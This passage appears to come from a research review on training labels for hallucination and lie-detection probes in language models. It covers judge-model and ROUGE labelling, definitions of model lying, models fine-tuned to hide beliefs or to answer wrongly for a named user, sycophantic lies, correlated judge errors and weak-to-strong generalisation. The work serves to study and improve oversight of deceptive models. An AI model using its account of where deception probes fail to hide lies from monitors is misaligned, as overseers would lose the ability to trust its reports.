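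Under ROUGE labels, the best detector in the table just counts words. ROUGE almost always marks long answers wrong (answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3), so any measure that tracks length will predict its labels. On Mistral, the correlation with length was 0.89 for Eigenscore and 0.80 for eRank. eRank depends on length because the activations of a five-token answer can't span more than five dimensions. The team had adapted eRank to detect hallucinations themselves, and it looked promising until they scored it against the judge's labels.

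They also tested the effect of length directly by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. One repetition raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964.

ROUGE lowers some scores instead of inflating them. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, switching from ROUGE to the judge raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832 and that of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The two graders disagreed less about Llama's answers, and the remaining mistakes may have been closer to random errors, which pull every AUROC towards 0.5.

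Answer length is also informative under judge labels. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate when they are wrong and that early mistakes lead to further ones. Refusals could also contribute, because the team counted them as hallucinations and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a one-word answer. On one dataset, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers labelled wrong. A refusal states nothing false, so scores on these labels reflect how well a detector recognises refusals as well as errors.

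Most work on this problem, including everything in the table, uses detectors that need no training labels, so ROUGE's mistakes could distort only their test scores. A trained probe would also learn from the mistakes. On Mistral's answers, it could reach an AUROC of 0.934 against ROUGE labels without learning anything about facts.

### Probes trained on three kinds of label

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science) and PopQA (facts about obscure people and things). They labelled the answers with ROUGE, AlignScore and a judge model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and trained probes on each set of labels. The probes used internal signals, including activations and attention patterns. Those trained on the judge's labels consistently had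 the highest AUROC.

This comparison favours the judge-trained probe. According to the paper's appendix, the team kept the evaluation labels fixed while changing the training labels, and used the judge's labels as ground truth. The judge therefore graded the test for all three kinds of probe, so any bias the judge-trained probe learned from the judge's labels would raise its score.

The size of that advantage depends on how often the judge is wrong. One person labelled 100 answers from each dataset, using the reference answer and searching the web where necessary.

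| Grader | Match with a person, TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, ROUGE agreed with the human grader only slightly more often than chance, while the judge disagreed on 6 of 100 answers. So few shared errors can't explain much of a lead for the judge-trained probe, so the judge's labels were very probably better for training. On PopQA, ROUGE was nearly as accurate as the judge, so if the judge-trained probe still had a clear lead, shared errors would be the first explanation to suspect. Scoring all the probes on human-labelled answers would settle this, but it would require more than the 100 answers per dataset that the team had.

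ROUGE did much better on TriviaQA and PopQA than it had on Mistral's answers, probably because Srey and colleagues told the model to output only the final answer. Their cut-off of 0.5 is stricter than Janiak and colleagues' 0.3, but it does little harm when the answers are as short as the references.

Good labels don't guarantee that a probe learns correctness in general. For Qwen-3-8B, a linear probe on the last token's activations averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on a different dataset of the same task type, such as science questions after training on trivia. When the task type also changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice, the average fell to 0.60. Labels for the multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers came from string matching, which is close to exact for such answers, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain the drop. The probe seems to have learned signs of a wrong answer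 that depend on the format.

### How a judge with web search labels single tokens

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, some true and some invented, so a single label for the whole text is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, September 2025) describes a way to label individual tokens. It focuses on entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

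The team collected more than 20,000 prompts on topics including medicine, law and famous people, and asked models for answers with as many specific details as possible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Its instructions were to judge whether each entity was correct in its context, so a real name in the wrong place counts as an error. A program matched each entity to the exact words of the answer, discarded any it couldn't find, and gave every token in an entity that entity's label.

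The team treated "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. They prompted Claude to look for things that the model had "clearly bullshitted", but also to be sceptical of obscure claims and not to guess. A true but poorly documented detail can therefore get the same label as an invented one.

The team checked Claude's labels in two ways. A person who couldn't see the labels researched 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The team also had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. Claude caught 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities from unchanged text.

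Whenever Claude picked out a phrase that overlapped a planted error, it labelled the phrase correctly, so it must have missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out. Tokens in those errors were treated as background, which counts as correct in training, though with only a tenth of the weight of entity tokens. In testing, the team scored only the entities that Claude had picked out, so a probe was not penalized for missing the errors that Claude missed.

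The team trained linear probes and probes that use LoRA, a method that adds small trainable parts to a network's layers. Because LoRA changes the model, a LoRA probe that performs well doesn't show that the information was readable in the original activations. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with the best of perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy as the baseline.

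| Test set | Best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The TriviaQA scores cover only clear cases, questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. On LongFact, the linear probe detected 65% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the supported ones.

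The LongFact score may include some of Claude's false alarms. Suppose one entity in five is really invented and the error rates from the Wikipedia test apply. Out of 100 entities, Claude flags the 20 invented ones and about 13 true ones, so 61% of its positive labels are right. If the false alarms were random, even a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of only

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.61 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.81$$

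The linear probe scored 0.867, so at that rate of invention it must also be predicting some of the false alarms. This argument fails if more than about 30% of the entities are invented, or if Claude makes fewer false alarms on real answers than on the rewritten passages. But obscure true details could plausibly cause predictable errors, since they are hard for Claude to verify and may also be unfamiliar to the probed model.

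The team had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 test answers. Against the new labels, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 on the 70B model. This is evidence that the probes don't simply copy mistakes peculiar to Sonnet. Sonnet and Opus could still share habits, such as what they do when a search finds nothing.

Obeso and colleagues published their labels, and Liang and Wang (2025) used them to train nonlinear probes in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. They report that these probes outperform linear ones, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because their LongFact results give identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures. Like the original probes, the new ones are trained on Claude's decisions about what counts as an entity and what counts as unsupported.

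### Mathematics and other models' text

The MATH result is surprising because the probes were trained on names, dates and similar details, and solutions to mathematics problems contain hardly any. A judge model graded the final answer of each of 500 solutions, and each solution's probe score was the highest score the probe gave any of its tokens. For the 70B model, the linear probe beat every baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.845, about the same as semantic entropy at 0.852.

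Taking the maximum score over all tokens makes length a possible confound again. If each token of a correct solution had an independent 0.1% chance of a high score, a 200-token solution would have an 18% chance of containing at least one high-scoring token, and an 800-token solution a 55% chance. Harder problems probably lead to longer solutions and more wrong answers, so a probe could do well here partly by responding to length. The paper reports no score for length alone. But perplexity and entropy also used the maximum over all tokens, and on the 70B model they reached only 0.780 and 0.689, so length probably doesn't explain the probe's whole lead. Comparing each probe with a word count would be an easy way to check, and such baselines are also useful outside hallucination detection.

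The probes also worked on text that the probed model hadn't written. Obeso and colleagues gave each of five models the other four models' answers, and the LoRA probes' AUROCs were typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Srey and colleagues got a similar result with some of their probes when a smaller model read Qwen-3-8B's claims.

This narrows down what the probes could be detecting. If they relied on a trace of uncertainty left over from writing the answer, they should fail on someone else's text. They may instead detect whether a statement fits what the reading model has learned. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes on larger models did better, and all the probes found errors in larger models' answers harder to detect, which is what one would expect if detection depends on the reader's knowledge. (Larger models also had more LoRA parameters, which could explain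 part of their lead.)

### The errors that judges still make

Judge models fixed the most damaging fault of word-overlap grading, which was rejecting correct answers because they were long or worded differently. Judge models still make errors, and whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on the information they have.

GPT-4o mini was too strict when it had a reference answer, and nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers. Claude, using web search, flagged too many true details. Gemini had neither aid and was too lenient. Srey and colleagues split long texts into single claims and compared Gemini's labels with a person's. Gemini received no evidence for the texts about books and labeled all 104 claims true. Its kappa was 0, although most of its labels may well have been right, since a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, accepted about nine in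 ten of the book claims. The team switched to GPT-5.4 mini for long texts, where it agreed better with people.

A better judge won't change the decision to count refusals as hallucinations, or to treat a detail as invented because a search found no support for it. Those decisions are part of how researchers define the concept being labeled. Researchers can find and count the other errors, as Janiak and colleagues did with three volunteers, because a factual question has an answer that doesn't depend on the grader.

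Unlike a factual label, Stockfish's mobility term can't be checked against a correct answer. An engine that scores mobility differently isn't more or less correct, and if a probe's output differs from the term, no expert can look up which is right. Stockfish's total score is more like a factual label because one side may really be winning, so McGrath and colleagues could tell that the formula was wrong about the queen captures.

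## How can lies be labelled when the label depends on what the model believes?

McGrath and colleagues could use the same Stockfish labels for every saved copy of AlphaZero, because those labels depend only on the position. Lie labels can't be reused this way. Suppose two language models both state that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the first answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks plainly, and the second always answers "Sydney", the first may be lying while the second is simply wrong. The texts are identical, so the label has to be a function of the text $x$ and the model $M$ that wrote it:

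$$c_{\text{Stockfish}} = f(x), \qquad c_{\text{lie}} = f(x, M)$$

Fine-tuning a model can change what it believes, and therefore which statements count as lies, even when the text stays the same. Nobody can look up a model's beliefs, so researchers use something they can observe instead.

### Three kinds of lie label

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compares these substitutes with a traditional philosophical definition. Under that definition, someone lies when they tell another person something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it.

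Instruction-based labels record whether a prompt told the model to be honest or to lie. Belief-based labels compare a statement with the answer the model gives when asked neutrally. A third method gives a judge model the conversation and a written definition of lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. The table applies each method to three awkward cases, using that paper's definition for the judge.

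| Case | Ordinary meaning | Instruction | Belief | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model told to be dishonest states a true fact | Not a lie | Lie | Honest | Honest |
| A model announces that its answer will be false, then gives it | Not a lie | Lie | Lie | Probably a lie |
| A model gives a true but misleading answer | Not a lie | Depends on the prompt | Honest | Lie |

The second case comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of model lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, introduces "a deceptive answer", and then writes that Ankara is in Luxembourg. As EleutherAI points out, the reply as a whole isn't a lie in the ordinary sense, because the model makes no attempt to mislead. Liars' Bench counts it as a lie because its last sentence contradicts what the model believes.

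### Labels from instructions

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely copied method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The researcher takes a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and inserts it as the model's reply, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict which prompt came before the statement. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so that the activations come from words like "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false.

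The labels record exactly which instruction the model was given. But the model didn't choose the words, and nobody checked what it believed, so the probe can succeed by detecting anything that the two prompts change. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the set of facts explained only 2.5%.

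They also tested the original prompts on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally. On its questions about known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the team tried many prompts on each dataset and reported the best.

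Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold using scores for single tokens, even though the probe judges a whole reply by its average score. When they corrected this, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

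### Labels from measured beliefs

Liars' Bench infers a model's belief from its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly without pressure to lie. If those answers are consistent, the benchmark labels a later statement that contradicts them a lie. Requiring consistency removes questions on which the model is guessing, but the model might not hold the same belief in the conversation where the supposed lie occurs.

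Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give two reasons why a statement that contradicts a model's other answers may not be a lie. The prompt may have changed what the model believes, so that the statement is sincere. Or the model may be following a learned reflex. Their example is a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It answers everyone else correctly, so comparing its answers would label the ones it gives Alice as lies, but it may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

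Cooney and colleagues therefore count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the same conversation. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead measure the default assistant's belief with five neutral answers and label anything that contradicts it a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They do this because users read the same falsehood whatever caused it. This makes role-play easy to label, but it also labels statements as lies when the model is only acting.

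Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues both point out that checking that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can label only the hidden beliefs that some method reveals, so the labelled lies may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

Cooney and colleagues' own test data show the difficulty of labelling lies by what a model believes. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief before its answer denied it. They also tested for the belief indirectly. For example, one model used feminine word forms for the user when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. Goldowsky-Dill-style probes had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for lies and honest answers) of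 0.52 on these fine-tuned models, compared with 0.85 on the original models when prompts told them to lie. A judge model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had selected the examples by looking for evidence in that same reasoning.

Even a belief-based label can depend on a faulty answer key. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. It labels a model as lying if it answers correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer marked as correct in each Llama-3.3-70B example. It disputed 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If all the disputed labels were wrong, and the errors were random within each class, then even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only

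$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (0.66 - 0.13) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.77$$

### Labels from a judge model

Hopkins and colleagues started with labels based on how a model's behaviour changed under pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the labels, using the conversations and background information such as the correct answers. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% of those for "self-sycophancy", in which a model favours text presented as its own. Many of the original labels had counted a changed answer as a lie, although models also change their answers at random.

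The judge's instructions depart from the ordinary meaning of lying in another way. The judge must not infer intent, and must count omissions, exaggerations and technically true but misleading statements as lies. The instructions also exclude honest mistakes, yet define one type of lie as any factually incorrect statement. These rules conflict when a false statement is an honest mistake, so two judges could follow the same instructions and label it differently.

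One of the researchers labelled 65 examples by hand to compare five judge models. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 matched 53 of these labels and GPT-4o matched 51. A difference of two is only weak grounds for choosing GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with the researcher on 60% of the games examples and 100% of the sycophancy examples, with the other kinds in between, but there were at most ten examples of each kind.

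### Judging a reply that reveals nothing

In August 2026, EleutherAI reported an experiment in which a judge could not tell from the reply whether it was false. The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired each of these questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which was false for the 60 that the model had answered correctly.

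Three judge models from different families separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. EleutherAI removed the reply and checked whether Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model, could answer the question correctly. This alone predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. For a yes-or-no predictor and equal numbers of each label, that means it predicted about 98 of the 120 labels correctly. Among the questions Qwen could answer, and among those it couldn't, the remaining separation was no better than chance.

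Language models train on heavily overlapping text, so the judge and the model it judges will probably both learn a common fact and may both miss a rare one. In EleutherAI's trivia questions, when one model failed a question, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with a baseline of roughly 23%.

The same overlap affects a judge that labels ordinary false statements without an answer key. The table shows what happens when a statement is false and the judge calls a statement a lie whenever it believes the statement is false.

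| Probed model | Judge | Correct label | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is false | Knows it is false | Lie | Lie |
| Believes it | Believes it | Honest mistake | Honest |
| Believes it | Knows it is false | Honest mistake | Lie |
| Knows it is false | Believes it | Lie | Honest |

This judge is right exactly when the two models agree. It can therefore do well on common knowledge without detecting lying, but it will fail when the probed model has information that the judge lacks.

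The second row shows how shared errors stay hidden. "Honest" is the right lie label, but if a researcher also uses the judge's opinion to mark claims as true or false, the shared error will be labelled true. A probe that repeats the error will then agree with the judge and be scored as correct. A second judge trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake.

### How similar are language models' errors?

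*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

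Some of this similarity may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the leaderboard will count their agreement as a shared error. Some wrong options would also tempt anyone, so random choice is a low standard of comparison, and it helps to compare the models with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

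The amount of overlap varies between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, and the scores for four pairs ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. These scores also depend on how often both models are wrong, so they aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' percentages.

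A vote among judges corrects fewer errors when the judges make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so for most of the questions the vote got wrong, some model had chosen the correct answer. Similarly, a majority vote of Hopkins and colleagues' five judges matched 51 of the 65 hand labels, two fewer than GPT-5 alone.

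Kim and colleagues also used single models as answer keys for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. A probe on a small model could get an inflated score in the same way when a larger model from the same company supplies the test labels.

### Different labels, different directions

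Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth label work on another in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its earlier answer to match a user who claimed expertise.

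That failure may occur because the model represents sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods, or because some of the examples aren't lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that an unsure model may switch its answer simply because of how the question is framed. Ying and colleagues found that the gap depends on training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model, before its training as an assistant, and 0.62 in the assistant version.

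To predict transfer, they compared the probes' directions. With $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the two directions and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the test activations, they computed

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This formula predicted a probe's AUROC on another dataset with an $r^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the directions. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Still, the result shows that a low cosine between two truth directions is poor evidence that the probes score texts differently, since the cosine also counts the thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary.

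A researcher can also change the labels and keep the texts fixed. Dies, Maynard and colleagues did this with sixteen open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). Their original probe separated true statements from everything else, including fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then retrained it with one of these groups counted as true.

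Counting the invented statements as true changed up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments, compared with at most 8.2% for the fictional ones. The largest changes were for word definitions, where the invented statements outnumbered the true ones by 3,500 to 2,469. That may have increased the effect, but relabelling the 2,448 fictional definitions changed far fewer judgments. Dies and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference, since the models had probably encountered the fictional places and characters in training but not the invented names. The label chosen for meaningless statements can therefore affect how a probe classifies ordinary facts.

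Lie probes have been even less stable. EleutherAI assembled 28 test sets covering lies, false denials, secrets and hallucinations, and tested five linear probes on them. Each probe did very well on some sets, but on at least one new set it gave deceptive examples significantly lower deception scores than honest ones.

### Is there a general truth direction?

Even if a probe trained on one kind of label does poorly on another, a single direction may still work for both. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it performed about as well as the best specialised probe on each dataset. They conclude that models contain both general truth directions and directions that apply only to particular kinds of statement, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of the two.

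Von Klinski and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that better labels can recover a general direction. They collected 8,916 replies, half from a helpful assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each reply came after the prompt that produced it, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. In the second, both the true and the false reply came after the character's prompt. The third used simple questions and a formatting rule that only the wrong answer obeyed. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

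| Training labels | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truth of simple statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions where the model must answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the formatting test, the first two probes nearly always scored the obedient wrong answer higher than the correct one, so they had learned something close to "follows instructions". Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding training questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. They still labelled answers by whether they were true, so truth and obedience were opposites in those examples. The new probe's formatting result isn't surprising, since they designed its training data to help it pass such tests, but they did not train it on the characters.

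But the two teams' general directions are probably different. In one of their datasets, Ying and colleagues tell the model to pretend to be dishonest. They label a *true* statement as the lie, because the user expects falsehoods. Von Klinski and colleagues label a true answer as true even when the prompt demands a false one. Each team's probes fit that team's labels well, although the two teams use opposite labels in nearly the same situation. At least two directions seem to work on ordinary facts, and the labels for unusual cases determine which one a probe finds.

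Von Klinski and colleagues also removed every question that the default assistant got wrong, so "true" and "what the assistant believes" became the same label, another case of perfect aliasing. Only questions that the model consistently gets wrong could show which of the two the probe detects. On those questions, a probe for truth should classify the model's sincere wrong answers as false, while a probe for belief should classify them as believed. People would have to check the answers, because a judge model might make the same mistakes.

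## Can a probe be more accurate than its labeler?

A probe can be more accurate than its labeler if the probed model's activations predict the concept well and the labeler's errors poorly. Training then averages out the errors. If the model also represents whatever causes the errors, such as the presence of an identity term, the probe can learn the errors along with the concept.

### Which errors a probe copies

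For a regression probe, this condition has an exact form. Let $c$ be the true value of the concept for an example and $e$ the labeler's error, so the label is $c + e$. Split each into the part that a linear function of the activations can predict, marked $h$, and a remainder, marked $r$:

$$c = c_h + c_r, \qquad e = e_h + e_r$$

With unlimited data and no penalty on its weights, a least-squares probe outputs $c_h + e_h$. The remainders are uncorrelated with every linear function of the activations, so the average squared errors are

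$$\text{labeler: } \mathbb{E}[e_h^2] + \mathbb{E}[e_r^2] \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } \mathbb{E}[e_h^2] + \mathbb{E}[c_r^2]$$

The probe reproduces in full the part of the labeler's errors that can be predicted from the activations, and removes the rest. It is more accurate than the labeler exactly when $\mathbb{E}[c_r^2] < \mathbb{E}[e_r^2]$, where $c_r$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the concept and of the errors that can't be predicted from the activations. So a probe can be more accurate than its labeler overall and still reproduce the labeler's biases.

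Yes-or-no labels work in much the same way. A flexible enough probe learns the more common label among texts with similar activations, so it corrects the labeler's mistakes where the labeler is usually right about such texts and repeats them where it is usually wrong.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improves on the weaker model by at least the amount by which the two disagree. In the formula above, this corresponds to $c_r = 0$, where everything the probe fails to predict is labeler error. Without that assumption, disagreement doesn't guarantee any improvement.

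### Experiments with a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the condition on activations from a mid-sized model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The labeler was a linear probe that answered science questions using only some of the activations. A second probe was trained on the labeler's answers to 13,000 questions. It could use all of the activations, so it could copy the labeler perfectly by ignoring the extra ones.

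The second probe barely improved on the labeler, and it agreed with the labeler much more often than the labeler was right. The team then randomly flipped some of the correct answers to make labels as inaccurate as the labeler's. A probe trained on these became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the team added random flips to one weak labeler's answers, the probe recovered roughly that labeler's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

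This is close to the comparison missing from the noise experiments described earlier, but the predictable errors here came from a weaker probe rather than from a chosen word.

Real labelers' errors usually fall between these extremes. In another experiment, the labeler was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the probes read features from two newer networks trained without labels. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 test images.

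| Network supplying the features | AlexNet itself | Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Burns and colleagues summarise such results as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeler}}$$

The student is the model trained on the labeler's answers, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct answers. The two probes recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between the labeler and the ceiling.

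Burns and colleagues mostly fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes, but they found similar trends with linear probes. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The team also added a term to the training loss that rewards a student for keeping its confident predictions even when they contradict the label. With the weakest labeler and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

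The gain nearly vanished when the labeler's answers were easy to copy. Burns and colleagues added the labeler's verdict to every prompt, in words such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. They warn that their main results may be too optimistic because their strong models had never learned to imitate weak models, whereas future models may be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones.

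Training for too long also increased copying. On the language tasks, stopping when performance on the correct labels peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points, but a researcher who has only the labeler's answers can't tell when that happens. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes the same sequence in a simplified image network with plenty of data, where the student first corrects labels and can later get worse.

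Recent theoretical papers differ on how much a student can improve on its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one simplified type of network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, but it also identifies conditions with no improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. A linear probe has little capacity of its own, so its main advantage over a labeler is what the probed model learned in pretraining.

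Predictable errors were also harder to overcome in newer experiments. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models learning addition did worse after training on their own biased answers than on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. Khan and Misri compared their pretrained model with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, using the same corrupted labels. The pretrained model lost about half as much accuracy as the simple one with 20% random errors, and nearly three quarters as much with errors between easily confused options.

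### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose errors follow a known rule. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a wrong rule when it names Bob.

In the main experiment, probes were trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels and then had to find the correct answers in Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. So a probe can often find the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. But because the probes were trained on correct labels, the experiment doesn't show that a probe can recover from bad ones.

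The study's baseline, a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and activations from Bob's prompts, is more informative about bad labels. The next table compares it with a probe trained on correct labels from Alice's prompts. Both use last-layer activations, and the figures are AUROCs against the true answers to hard questions.

| Question | Bob's rule | Trained on Bob's labels | Trained on correct labels |
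|---|---|---|---|
| Is this product review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Does one sentence imply the other? | The second sentence contains a negation word | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Is this subtraction right? | The first digit is one too high | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Is this city the regional capital? | It is the region's largest city | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The figures average 0.53 and 0.87 across the datasets. The correct answers were almost as readable in Bob's prompts, where a probe trained on correct labels reached 0.86. The first row resembles the result of labeling sentiment with a word list, except that here fine-tuning ensured that the model represented the equivalent of the list's labels.

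The capitals dataset is an exception, as the condition predicts. Mallen and colleagues report that the models had trouble learning Bob's errors on it, so a probe had less to copy. The rule may also produce fewer errors, since a region's largest city is often its capital.

Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but some on later layers switched to tracking the model's output. A test on Alice's prompts can't show which of the two a probe tracks, because there the output and the truth are the same. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose score above guessing is within 5% of the best layer's.

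### Truth probes without a labeler

A researcher who distrusts every available labeler could try to do without one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains a probe to give each a probability of being true. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two probabilities, the loss for one question is

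$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that stays near one half on both.

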